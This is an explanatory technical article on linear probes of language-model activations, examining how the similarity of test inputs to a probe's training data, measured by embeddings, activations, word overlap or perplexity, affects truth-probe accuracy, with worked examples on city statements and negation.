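# How similarity between test inputs and a probe's training data affects what the probe can decode

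## What does a probe measure, and why ask how similar its test inputs are?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger model to predict a labelled property of the model's input or output, such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a statement is true. Training changes only the classifier's weights, not the larger model's. Researchers in natural language processing developed the method in the mid-2010s to find out what linguistic information neural networks contain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes as among the most widely used tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. In AI safety, some researchers hope that a probe could detect lying that is not evident from a model's text.

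Probes often score well on inputs similar to their training data and worse on other inputs. This is a practical problem for a probe used as a lie detector, because it will be used on inputs that nobody thought to train it on. It also makes probe scores harder to interpret, which matters because researchers cite them as evidence of what a model represents.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B (2023), this vector has 5,120 entries. Anyone training a probe has to pick a layer and a token position. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the most common target is the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and a typical position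 is the last token.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. One of their datasets will serve as a running example. Its statements all have the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each city appears in one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the layer 15 activation at the full stop ending each statement. They had earlier swapped activations between true and false statements and found that activations around that position influence whether the model then labels the statement true.

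Each statement gives an activation $x$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A linear probe computes the score $w^\top x + b$, where the weight vector $w$ is the probe direction. There are two common ways to find this direction.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

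and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. Confident mistakes cost the most.

The difference of class means needs no search. With $\mu^+$ the average activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones,

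$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose activations also vary with the size of the city, along a direction not quite at right angles to the one for truth. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel that interference, but the plain difference of means does not. The tilt helps on test data from the same distribution. Marks and Tegmark get the same tilt in their own method by using $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. They prove that logistic regression finds this direction when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. But $\Sigma$ is specific to the training data, so they apply the correction only when training and test statements come from the same dataset. The best direction for one dataset need not be the best for another, even if truth has a fixed direction.

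### Accuracy, AUROC and distribution shift

Decoding accuracy is the share of test examples whose label the probe predicts correctly at a fixed threshold, usually a probability of one half. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

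Accuracy and AUROC can diverge on unfamiliar inputs. If we tested the cities probe on statements about Spanish vocabulary and every score rose by the same amount, large enough that the probe labeled every statement true, its accuracy on a balanced test set would drop to 50%. Its AUROC would not change, because the ranking would be intact and only the threshold would be in the wrong place. An AUROC of 0.2 would mean that the probe mostly ranks false statements above true ones, so its direction still carries information about truth, but with the wrong sign.

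Moving from cities to Spanish words is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between a probe's training inputs and its test inputs. In the mildest kind, covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between input and label stays the same. It is fair to assume this for sentences, since "Paris is in France" is true in any dataset. The assumption may fail for activations, because the same region of activation space can hold mostly true statements in one dataset and mostly false ones in another.

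### What a random split tests

The standard way to check a probe is to test it on a randomly held-out part of the data. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and, when they test on that same dataset, use the other 20%. This catches a probe that has only memorised its examples, but little else. A held-out statement from the cities dataset has the same template and topic as the training statements, and nearly always names a country that appears in them. Each city also supplies two statements with opposite labels, so for about four in five held-out statements, the other statement about the same city is in the training set.

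The lie-detection case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. For each language model, it has around 450 statements with 6 to 12 transcripts each. It assigns whole statements to training or test, so no statement occurs in both. It also scores each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training data, to test whether the probe detects lying in general or only the kind it was trained on.

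Criticism of random splits predates the current work on probes. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued that random splits make language-processing systems look better than they are. One alternative is to bias the split, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. But even the worst-case splits often underestimated the error on fresh samples from the same domain, and Søgaard and colleagues preferred using several independent test sets. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making hard splits, shows how much the choice of split can matter. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, the same type of classifier reached 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits. Points in a plane are very different from activations, so these results don't show how large the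 gap would be for probes.

For probes there is more direct evidence. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's internal registration that it is being tested. The usual test set for these probes has 400 prompts. A classifier that only counted words, with no language model involved, recovered the label at an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts left out of its training. Words like "choice" and "would" marked the test prompts, "write" and "message" the ordinary ones. Any direction that tracks the format of a prompt will therefore score well on this set. (It was not a contest between word counts and probes, as Noël points out: the word counter was trained on the test set's own labels, and the probes were not.)

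In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a paper on representations of moral reasoning, two classifiers built on weighted word counts scored 1.000 in-domain, but 0.500 and 0.438 on a clean set without the training templates. The activation probe scored 0.594 on the clean set, which is weak evidence of information beyond the wording.

The cities dataset is better protected because its countries are balanced, so a word counter can use almost nothing in it. But balancing removes only the regularities that somebody thought of.

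### Two readings of a high score

Suppose the cities probe labels 99% of its held-out statements correctly. It may be detecting a general representation of truth, which the model encodes in the same form across topics, wordings and tasks. Or it may be detecting a context-bound regularity, which correlates with truth among statements like these but not everywhere.

Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a candidate for the second. Beijing and China are closely associated, and in the cities template the associated pairs are the true ones. Adding "not" to the sentence flips its truth value but leaves the association in place. They measured something similar, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, and found 0.85 for the cities statements and −0.63 for their negations.

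If the probe has found a general representation, it should do about as well on Spanish vocabulary, negations or facts about companies as on cities, provided the model knows the facts. If it has found a regularity specific to the training context, its performance should decline as test inputs share less with that context. AUROC should fall to about 0.5 where the regularity is absent, and lower where it is reversed, as when a probe that relies on association is tested on negations. Negation is therefore a popular test. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations of the same facts. Early support for the context-bound reading came from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which reported that two prominent methods for finding truth in activations failed to generalise even in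 very basic ways.

Many cases fall between the two readings. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a small example with squares and circles, each either red or blue. The difference between the mean activations of squares and circles is $u_{\text{red}}$ among the red shapes and $u_{\text{blue}}$ among the blue ones, and $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between these two differences. A probe trained on red shapes then separates the means of the blue squares and circles by $\alpha \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert$. At $\alpha = 1$ the separation is the full $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert$, at 0 the probe no longer separates the means, and below 0 it reverses their order. A model's truth directions for cities and for companies could well have a cosine of 0.5.

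A probe can also score highly when the model has learned nothing about the property, because nearly any smooth quantity can be decoded linearly from enough varied features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through fixed random functions into an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

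One check that Kutluozen and colleagues propose is to train the probe under one condition and test it under another. For their image models, the second condition is a different visual style. They caution that failure counts against the strong claim that the property linearly dominates the representation, but success does not prove it. The probe would also fail on a property that the model encodes faithfully along a curve. In their simulation, even this check no longer distinguished the random network from the trained one at large widths.

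### The argument from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain activity to decode what a person was looking at. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue that the conclusions a decoding result supports depend on how much the test stimuli differ from the training stimuli.

Their first example is a decoder trained on brain responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on new recordings of responses to the same two pictures. Success would show only that the two pictures evoke different responses. The decoder would work even on responses from the retina, which doesn't sort cats from dogs, because the images differ. Using many more pictures does not help if training and test use the same ones, since a linear decoder has a weight for every response channel and can fit itself to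 particular images. To support the claim that a brain region separates cats from dogs, one has to train the decoder on pictures of some cats and dogs and test it on pictures of others. A decoder of retinal responses should fail that test.

Even if a probe succeeds on new animals, we don't know which features carry the distinction. It might be the shape of the ears or of the eyes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest using artificial pictures that contain only some of these features. An even bigger step is to train the probe on what people see and test it on what they imagine. In each case, the result supports claims only about the population that the test stimuli come from.

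For language models, the first step is uninformative because the same sentence yields the same activation each time (give or take rounding error). A random split of the cities data corresponds to testing on different cats and dogs. But a decoder that relies on raw image differences fails on new photographs of animals, whereas one that relies on words can still succeed on new prompts from a familiar source, as the word counter's 0.993 shows. So a random split of templated text provides weaker evidence than the equivalent test with photographs, and a claim about truth in general needs test statements that differ from the training statements in topic and wording. One can measure how much they differ, for instance by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts.

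### Similar to which training data?

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes two datasets that affect every probe's score. The model is trained on the original dataset, and the probe is trained and tested on the probing dataset. For a language model, the original dataset is mostly pretraining text.

An input can be similar to the model's pretraining data but not to the probe's training data, or the reverse. A plain encyclopaedia sentence about a composer's birthplace resembles a lot of pretraining text but very little in a probing dataset about numbers. A sentence full of typos with its clauses in the wrong order is rare in pretraining text, but it is similar to the probe's training data if the probe was trained on hundreds of sentences like it.

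Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the distance from pretraining data. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order, negation and translation. Then they trained a fresh probe on each altered version and tested it on that same version, so that the probe's training and test inputs always matched. To estimate how far a version lay from the pretraining data they used perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text:

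$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big),$$

for a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$. The measure is indirect, but for the OLMo models, whose pretraining text is public, it agreed closely with counts of how often the statements' phrases occur there.

On simple true/false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. A mismatch between the probe's training and test data cannot explain the drop. Haller and colleagues attribute it to brittle representations in the model, though enough typos may also make it unclear which fact a statement is about.

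Negation, by contrast, did not raise perplexity, and a non-linear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as before. But in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes of the same design had failed on negated statements when trained on affirmative ones. The more likely cause of that failure is the lack of negated statements in the training data.

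## How is similarity to the training data measured?

Measuring how far a test input lies from a probe's training data involves choosing how to turn texts into points in a space and how to compare one test point with a whole set of training points. Either choice can change which inputs count as similar. Other measures only count words, which takes less compute. Perplexity measures distance from the pretraining data rather than from the probe's training data.

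### Text embeddings or activations?

Developers train a sentence-embedding model to map each whole text to one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors, called embeddings, do not depend on the probed model, so the same similarity scores can be used for probes of many models. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) used Sentence-T5, which outputs 768 numbers per text. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) embedded hospital discharge summaries with a Jina encoder that accepts at most 8,192 tokens, splitting longer notes into chunks and averaging the chunks' embeddings.

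Embeddings of this kind mostly reflect topic and wording. "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China" would probably have nearly the same embedding, although only the first is true. This is suitable because the measure should describe a statement's context, while the probe decodes whether the statement is true. But an embedding may not reflect details that change the probed model's activations, such as a missing full stop or the formatting of a chat prompt.

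Similarity can instead be measured using the probed model's own activations, at the layer and token the probe was trained on. Any change to the input that affects the probe's score must also change these activations. But activations encode the labelled property as well as the context, so a statement that the model represents as emphatically true could lie far from the training mean and still be easy to classify.

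Activations also vary for reasons that have little to do with content. For example, if the training statements end in a full stop and the test questions in a question mark, their final tokens differ regardless of meaning. To correct for this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtract from each activation the mean of all activations at the same token. According to *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), activation vectors also grow longer from layer to layer in standard transformers, so a Euclidean distance of 10 means something different at layer 15 than at layer 30. Angles avoid this problem but discard any information carried by the length. *TrustMix* (2026) detected unfamiliar inputs better by averaging distances over several intermediate layers than by using only the last layer. For a probe, the natural choice is the layer it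 was trained on, with other layers as a check.

### Comparing one point with many

Let $z$ be the vector of a test input and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those of the training inputs. The most common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest extension to a training set takes the nearest example, and a more stable one averages over the set $N_k(z)$ of the $k$ nearest:

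$$s_{\text{nearest}}(z) = \max_i \cos(z, z_i), \qquad s_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \cos(z, z_i).$$

If similarity is measured to the single nearest training example, one near-duplicate is enough to push the score close to 1. In a random split of the cities dataset, most held-out statements would score as very similar to the training data only because it contains a nearly identical statement with the opposite label. Averaging over more neighbours reduces this effect. Yauney and colleagues found that scores from the single nearest document and from the nearest 1,000 correlated at 0.95, but they were searching corpora of hundreds of millions of documents. The number of neighbours, $k$, probably matters more with only a few hundred training statements.

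One can also compare $z$ with the training mean $\bar z$ instead of with individual training examples, using either the cosine or the distance $\lVert z - \bar z \rVert$. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) takes the cosine between the means of two datasets. This gives a single number for the whole test set, so it can't be used to rank the test examples by similarity.

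Mahalanobis distance also starts from the mean, but it measures each deviation relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe the version that is standard for image classifiers. It has a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance pooled over the deviations from those means, and it scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. This works well when each class forms a tight cluster, as the classes of a well-trained image classifier tend to. The classes of a truth probe are "true" and "false", and each of them may cover every topic in the dataset, so class means need not help much.

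A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a probe's training set has four statements, two about cities and two about companies, and their embeddings have only two coordinates: $(-4, 1)$, $(-4, -1)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$. The mean is $(0, 0)$. The variance is 16 along the first coordinate, which separates the topics, and 1 along the second. For three test statements, the Euclidean distances to the nearest training statement and to the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance, are:

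| Test statement | Position | To nearest example | To training mean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 4.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (6, 1) | 2.00 | 6.08 | 1.80 |
| C | (0, 3) | 4.47 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Distance to the nearest training example makes B the most familiar statement and C the least. Distance to the mean makes A the most familiar and B the least. Mahalanobis distance ranks them A, B, C, from most to least familiar. It places B ahead of C because the training statements vary more along the first coordinate than the second, so moving six units along the first adds only $6^2/16 = 2.25$ to the squared distance, while moving three units along the second adds 9. Both mean-based measures give A a distance of zero, although no training statement lies near it.

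Which of these orders is right depends on the probe. A linear probe trained on both topics might work well at A, which lies between them, but it might not if it relies on topic-specific cues.

Mahalanobis distance has a further problem when there are fewer training statements than entries in the activations (5,120 for LLaMA-2-13B), because the covariance matrix then has no inverse. The usual remedy is to regularise the matrix by adding a small constant to the variance in every direction, but this reduces the influence of low-variance directions. If the training data have a variance of 0.001 in some direction, the formula multiplies a squared deviation there by 1,000 without the constant, but only by about 10 with a constant of 0.1. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in low-variance directions, nearest-neighbour distances barely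 separate them and regularised Mahalanobis distances fail too. A linear probe can still put a large weight on such a direction, so its accuracy could change a lot while the measured distance hardly changes.

Computation is a smaller concern. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour methods must compare every new input with stored examples, which is slow for large datasets, while Mahalanobis distance needs only means and a covariance. *TrustMix* estimated these from 1% of the training data in ImageNet, an image collection. Most probing datasets are small enough that either method runs quickly.

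### Counting words

Surface measures don't require embeddings. One measure of word overlap divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. The training statement "The city of Baghdad is in China" has an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56, with "The city of Lima is in Peru" and 7/8, or 0.88, with "The city of Baghdad is not in China". By this measure, the negated statement is much closer to the training data than an ordinary held-out statement is, even though negation is among the changes most likely to make a truth probe fail.

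Word counts can measure similarity better when common words count for less. Zhan and colleagues included this among their methods for finding similar patients, weighting single words and word pairs by rarity and comparing patients by cosine similarity. They tested each method by using the share of a patient's five nearest neighbours who died as the patient's risk score. Weighted word counts gave an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.729 for the Jina embeddings and 0.742 for a newer embedding model. Choosing patients at random gave 0.499.

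For whole datasets, one can compare distributions of words or word pairs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they diverge. Length is even simpler to check. A researcher can plot the number of tokens per text in both datasets and report the difference in means, or the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This is worth doing even when embeddings are the main measure, because a difference in length can affect many other measures.

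### Perplexity is a measure of something else

Perplexity helps show whether an input resembles the language model's training data, and Haller and colleagues used it for this purpose. It cannot measure similarity to the probe's training set, because that set is not used to calculate perplexity.

Perplexity also reflects properties other than familiarity. Li and Kim note that word frequency, length, plausibility and world knowledge all influence the probability a model assigns to a sentence. The last two are a particular problem for truth probes, because models tend to assign lower probability to false statements. In the cities dataset, where truth and log probability correlate strongly, sorting individual statements by perplexity would partly sort them by label, and a high-perplexity group would consist mostly of false statements. Haller and colleagues avoided this by averaging perplexity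 over each altered dataset, with true and false statements together.

### Crowded embeddings

A cosine of 0.93 sounds like strong similarity, but in some spaces it is what two arbitrary texts get. Zhan and colleagues show this with records of patients with 11 types of cancer. They compared each patient's discharge summary with those of the five nearest neighbours and with those of five random patients, using two embedding models:

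| Embedding model | Mean cosine, five nearest | Mean cosine, five random |
|---|---|---|
| Jina | 0.972 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.789 | 0.626 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, a typical random patient would count as similar in the Jina space, while a typical nearest neighbour would count as dissimilar in the Qwen space. Yet the two models were about equally good at finding informative neighbours (AUROCs of 0.729 and 0.742, as given above). One model's neighbours were also closer than random patients in the other model's space. So the crowding made the absolute similarity values incomparable between models but affected the ranking of patients relatively little.

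Researchers call this crowding "anisotropy", meaning that the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. A large component that every vector shares pushes their cosines into a narrow range near 1. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0, and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have a cosine of −1. If all of them get a third coordinate of 10, the cosines become 0.990 and 0.980.

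Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding in four early transformer models to a handful of dimensions they called "rogue dimensions". In the final layer of GPT-2, two random tokens had an average cosine of 0.885, and a single dimension out of 768 contributed 76% of it. A dimension with the same value for every token would barely affect how pairs rank by similarity, but in the later layers the rogue dimensions also drove the differences between pairs. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the pairs that counted as similar were largely different. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Since many probes use the activation at a final full stop, raw cosine there might mostly reflect the length of the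 text.

Outlying dimensions still inflate cosine similarity in some recent models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. The average cosine between these directions was 0.960 in Google's Gemma-3-4B and 0.965 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting one outlying dimension to zero reduced these averages to 0.643 and 0.673. In the Qwen and Llama models, the same step changed the cosine by at most 0.002. Outliers can also lower similarity. In Gemma-3-1B, removing one raised the cosine from 0.540 to 0.642.

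Standard corrections include subtracting the mean vector, rescaling every dimension to unit variance, and removing the directions of highest variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) objects that removing directions discards information and requires deciding how many to drop. Another correction, whitening, transforms the vectors so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix, after which the ordinary distance from the mean equals the Mahalanobis distance. These corrections can have a large effect. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of research papers on transportation, the median cosine between two arbitrary papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after the study subtracted the mean, removed one direction and rescaled.

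Subtracting each dataset's own mean removes part of the shift that the measure is supposed to detect, so the mean should come from the training data or a fixed reference set. Subtracting the training mean moves it to the origin, where it has no direction. The cosine to it is then undefined, so researchers have to use a distance instead.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which compared probe directions instead of inputs, cosine similarity predicted transfer well only after weighting by the covariance.

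### Similarity that did not track accuracy

Yauney and colleagues tested the common assumption that language models do better on tasks whose text is similar to their pretraining data. They started with a case where the assumption ought to hold. They had Pythia-6.9B, which was pretrained on a mostly English corpus called the Pile, classify posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Then they translated the posts into six other languages. The model scored highest in English, whose word distribution was closest to the Pile's, and its score tended to fall as they translated more of each post.

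The pattern disappeared across different tasks. Yauney and colleagues correlated six measures, including word-pair divergence, nearest-document cosine and perplexity, with the scores of three models on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench Lite, a varied benchmark suite. None of the correlations was significant after correction for 30 comparisons. The strongest, −0.67 between word-pair divergence and the score of Flan-T5 XL, had the expected sign, though, and with fewer than 20 tasks the tests could easily have missed moderate effects. Yauney and colleagues also acknowledge that all the benchmarks may be so close to the pretraining corpora that the remaining differences hardly matter.

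The measures did not correlate significantly with one another either. One measure, MAUVE, compares two sets of texts as distributions over an embedding space. For the pretraining corpus C4, MAUVE's correlation with nearest-document cosine similarity was −0.48, although both should rise with similarity and used the same Sentence-T5 embeddings.

Yauney and colleagues also tested a setting closer to that of a probe. They took a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and compared each validation example with both the labelled fine-tuning examples and the pretraining corpus. Examples the model classified correctly were no more similar to either than those it misclassified. However, the validation examples came from a random split of the benchmark, so few of them may be very unlike the training data.

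They also used the same forum posts with a different question, whether each post had appeared before or after noon. The texts were almost exactly as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy was at chance. Differences in difficulty can therefore outweigh any effect of similarity. The same could happen if a probe's test sets differ in how hard their statements are. This is one reason to compare the probe's accuracy on each test set with that of a reference probe trained on the same kind of data as that set.

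### A shift that distance did not detect

A distance score can also fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) audited skin-lesion classifiers trained on images from the ISIC 2018 collection. Each classifier turned an image into a vector of 16 numbers. Tran tested whether distance from the training images' vectors separated unfamiliar inputs, smartphone photographs from the PAD-UFES-20 collection, from held-out ISIC images.

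Averaged over 13 trained versions of the classifier, the AUROC was 0.402 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.418 for cosine to the nearest class mean and 0.414 for distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, all below chance. In every version, the smartphone photographs had a lower median Mahalanobis distance to the training data than the held-out ISIC images did. But the vectors did contain information about an image's source. When Tran trained new classifiers on the same 16 numbers to distinguish the two collections, their average AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81.

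This was an unusually hard case for distance scores because the original adversarial training was designed to make the two collections indistinguishable, using unlabelled images from PAD-UFES-20 itself. With an ordinary ResNet-50, distance scores reached 0.828 and trained classifiers at least 0.977. That comparison uses only one network, which has a different architecture and produces 2,048 numbers per image, so it can't show that the adversarial training caused the failure. The trained classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples of both collections, while the distance scores used only ISIC data.

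Language models don't normally undergo training of this kind, so results below chance may be rare for probes. The gap between distances and trained classifiers is a more general concern, and it also appeared in the ordinary network. A researcher who already has samples of the training and test inputs can easily train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, which checks whether the inputs have shifted despite a small measured distance.

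### What to report about the measure

A study that relates a probe's accuracy to similarity should give enough detail for a reader to tell what "similar" means in it:

- The embedding model, or the layer and token position of the activations, and how the study handled texts that were too long.
- The exact comparison, including the value of $k$, the use of class means and the constant added to the covariance. Tran fixed $k = 10$ before computing any nearest-neighbour result and reported $k = 1$ and $k = 50$ as checks, which rules out choosing the value that gives the neatest curve.
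- Any correction for crowding, and the data from which the study computed it.
- Typical values for random pairs of texts and for held-out examples from the training distribution. Without them, nobody can interpret a cosine of 0.9. When training examples serve as this baseline, the study has to exclude each example's match with itself, and preferably its near-duplicates.
- How strongly the measure correlates with the label and with text length.
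- Whether the main result holds under a measure of a different type, such as word overlap alongside embeddings. If the order of the test examples changes, the study should show both results.
- How well a trained classifier can tell the training inputs from the test inputs.

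## Why would accuracy fall as inputs become less similar?

A linear probe computes $w^\top x + b$ for each input, which includes no measure of how similar $x$ is to the training data. If accuracy falls along with similarity, something else must be changing too. A model with only two features shows what that could be, and also shows that a probe can stay accurate on very dissimilar inputs and fail on very similar ones.

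### A model with two features

Suppose a language model's activations have just two entries. One is a general feature, which is higher for true statements than for false ones whatever the topic. The other is a context feature, such as the association between city and country in the cities dataset. In the training data, true statements average 2 higher than false ones on the general feature and 4 higher on the context feature, so the difference between the class means is $\delta = (2, 4)$. Within each class, the two features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

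The best linear probe has direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. Here $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$. The context feature gets the larger weight because it is more informative in training.

How well a probe $w$ ranks statements depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class means along $w$ divided by the spread within the classes:

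$$s = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one is also normal, with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the binormal formula. In training, $s = (1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4)/\sqrt{5} = 4.47$ and the AUROC is 0.999.

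Now keep the probe and the general feature as they are and change only the difference between the classes on the context feature:

| Context difference in the test data | $s$ | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the best probe for these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as in training) | 4.47 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.736 | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.943 |
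| −4 | −2.68 | 0.029 | 0.999 |

A probe that used only the general feature would score 0.921 in every row. The trained probe does worse once the context signal has mostly gone, because the context feature then adds noise to the probe's output and little or no signal. When the context feature reverses, the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

AUROC also falls unevenly, by 0.028 as the probe loses the first half of the context signal and by another 0.235 as it loses the second half. A probe can therefore lose much of what it relies on while its AUROC barely changes, and then get worse quickly.

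Different causes can produce the same low AUROC. The probe's AUROC is 0.624 either if the context difference is −0.5, a slight reversal, or if the context signal is absent and the general difference has shrunk from 2 to 1, as it might if the model represents the truth of unfamiliar sentences less clearly. Training a reference probe on the test distribution would distinguish these cases, because its AUROC would be 0.928 in the first and 0.760 in the second. But a high score from a reference probe doesn't prove that there is a general representation, because in the last row of the table it reaches 0.999 mostly by using the reversed context feature.

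Similar models appear in older work on classifiers. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) assumes Gaussian "invariant" and "environmental" features and derives the same optimal weights, which are proportional to the inverse covariance times the vector of means. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) notes that if a linear classifier relies heavily on a spurious feature, flipping that feature's sign in a single example can lower a margin of about 1 by about 2, which puts the example on the wrong side of the boundary. In the model above, the average true statement lies at $(1, 2)$ and scores $1 + 4 = 5$. With the context feature reversed, it scores $1 - 4 = -3$.

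### Negated statements as a real reversal

Negated city statements can behave much like the last row of the table. To separate the two features in a real model, one can compare how truth changes the activations of affirmative and of negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the formulas. With $t_A$ the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements,

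$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N.$$

Here $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a "polarity" direction along which the difference between true and false changes sign when statements are negated. In the two-feature model, $t_A = (2, 4)$ and $t_N = (2, -4)$. Their sum, $(4, 0)$, isolates the general feature, and their difference, $(0, 8)$, isolates the context feature.

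Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed a pair of directions like this through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on held-out ones from layer 4 onward. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, but those from the middle layers did well. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more.

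The two-feature model predicts this change. If the classes differ by $g$ on the general feature and by $c$ on the context feature, the probe has weights $(g, c)$, and its scores for negated statements differ by $g^2 - c^2$ between the classes. The probe ranks the classes correctly only if $g$ is larger than $c$.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used the same city statements but with a prompt that asked the model whether each one was true. Laubrock reports results as $d'$, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. Since $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$, it equals $s$ whenever the binormal formula holds. Probes trained on affirmative statements had a $d'$ of −1.28 on negated ones in the base version of OLMo 2 7B and −1.43 in that of Apertus 1.5 8B, or AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16. Probes trained on the negated statements had an AUROC of 1 in both models. Laubrock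 attributes the below-chance transfer to a direction that encoded whether city and country belong together, regardless of the "not".

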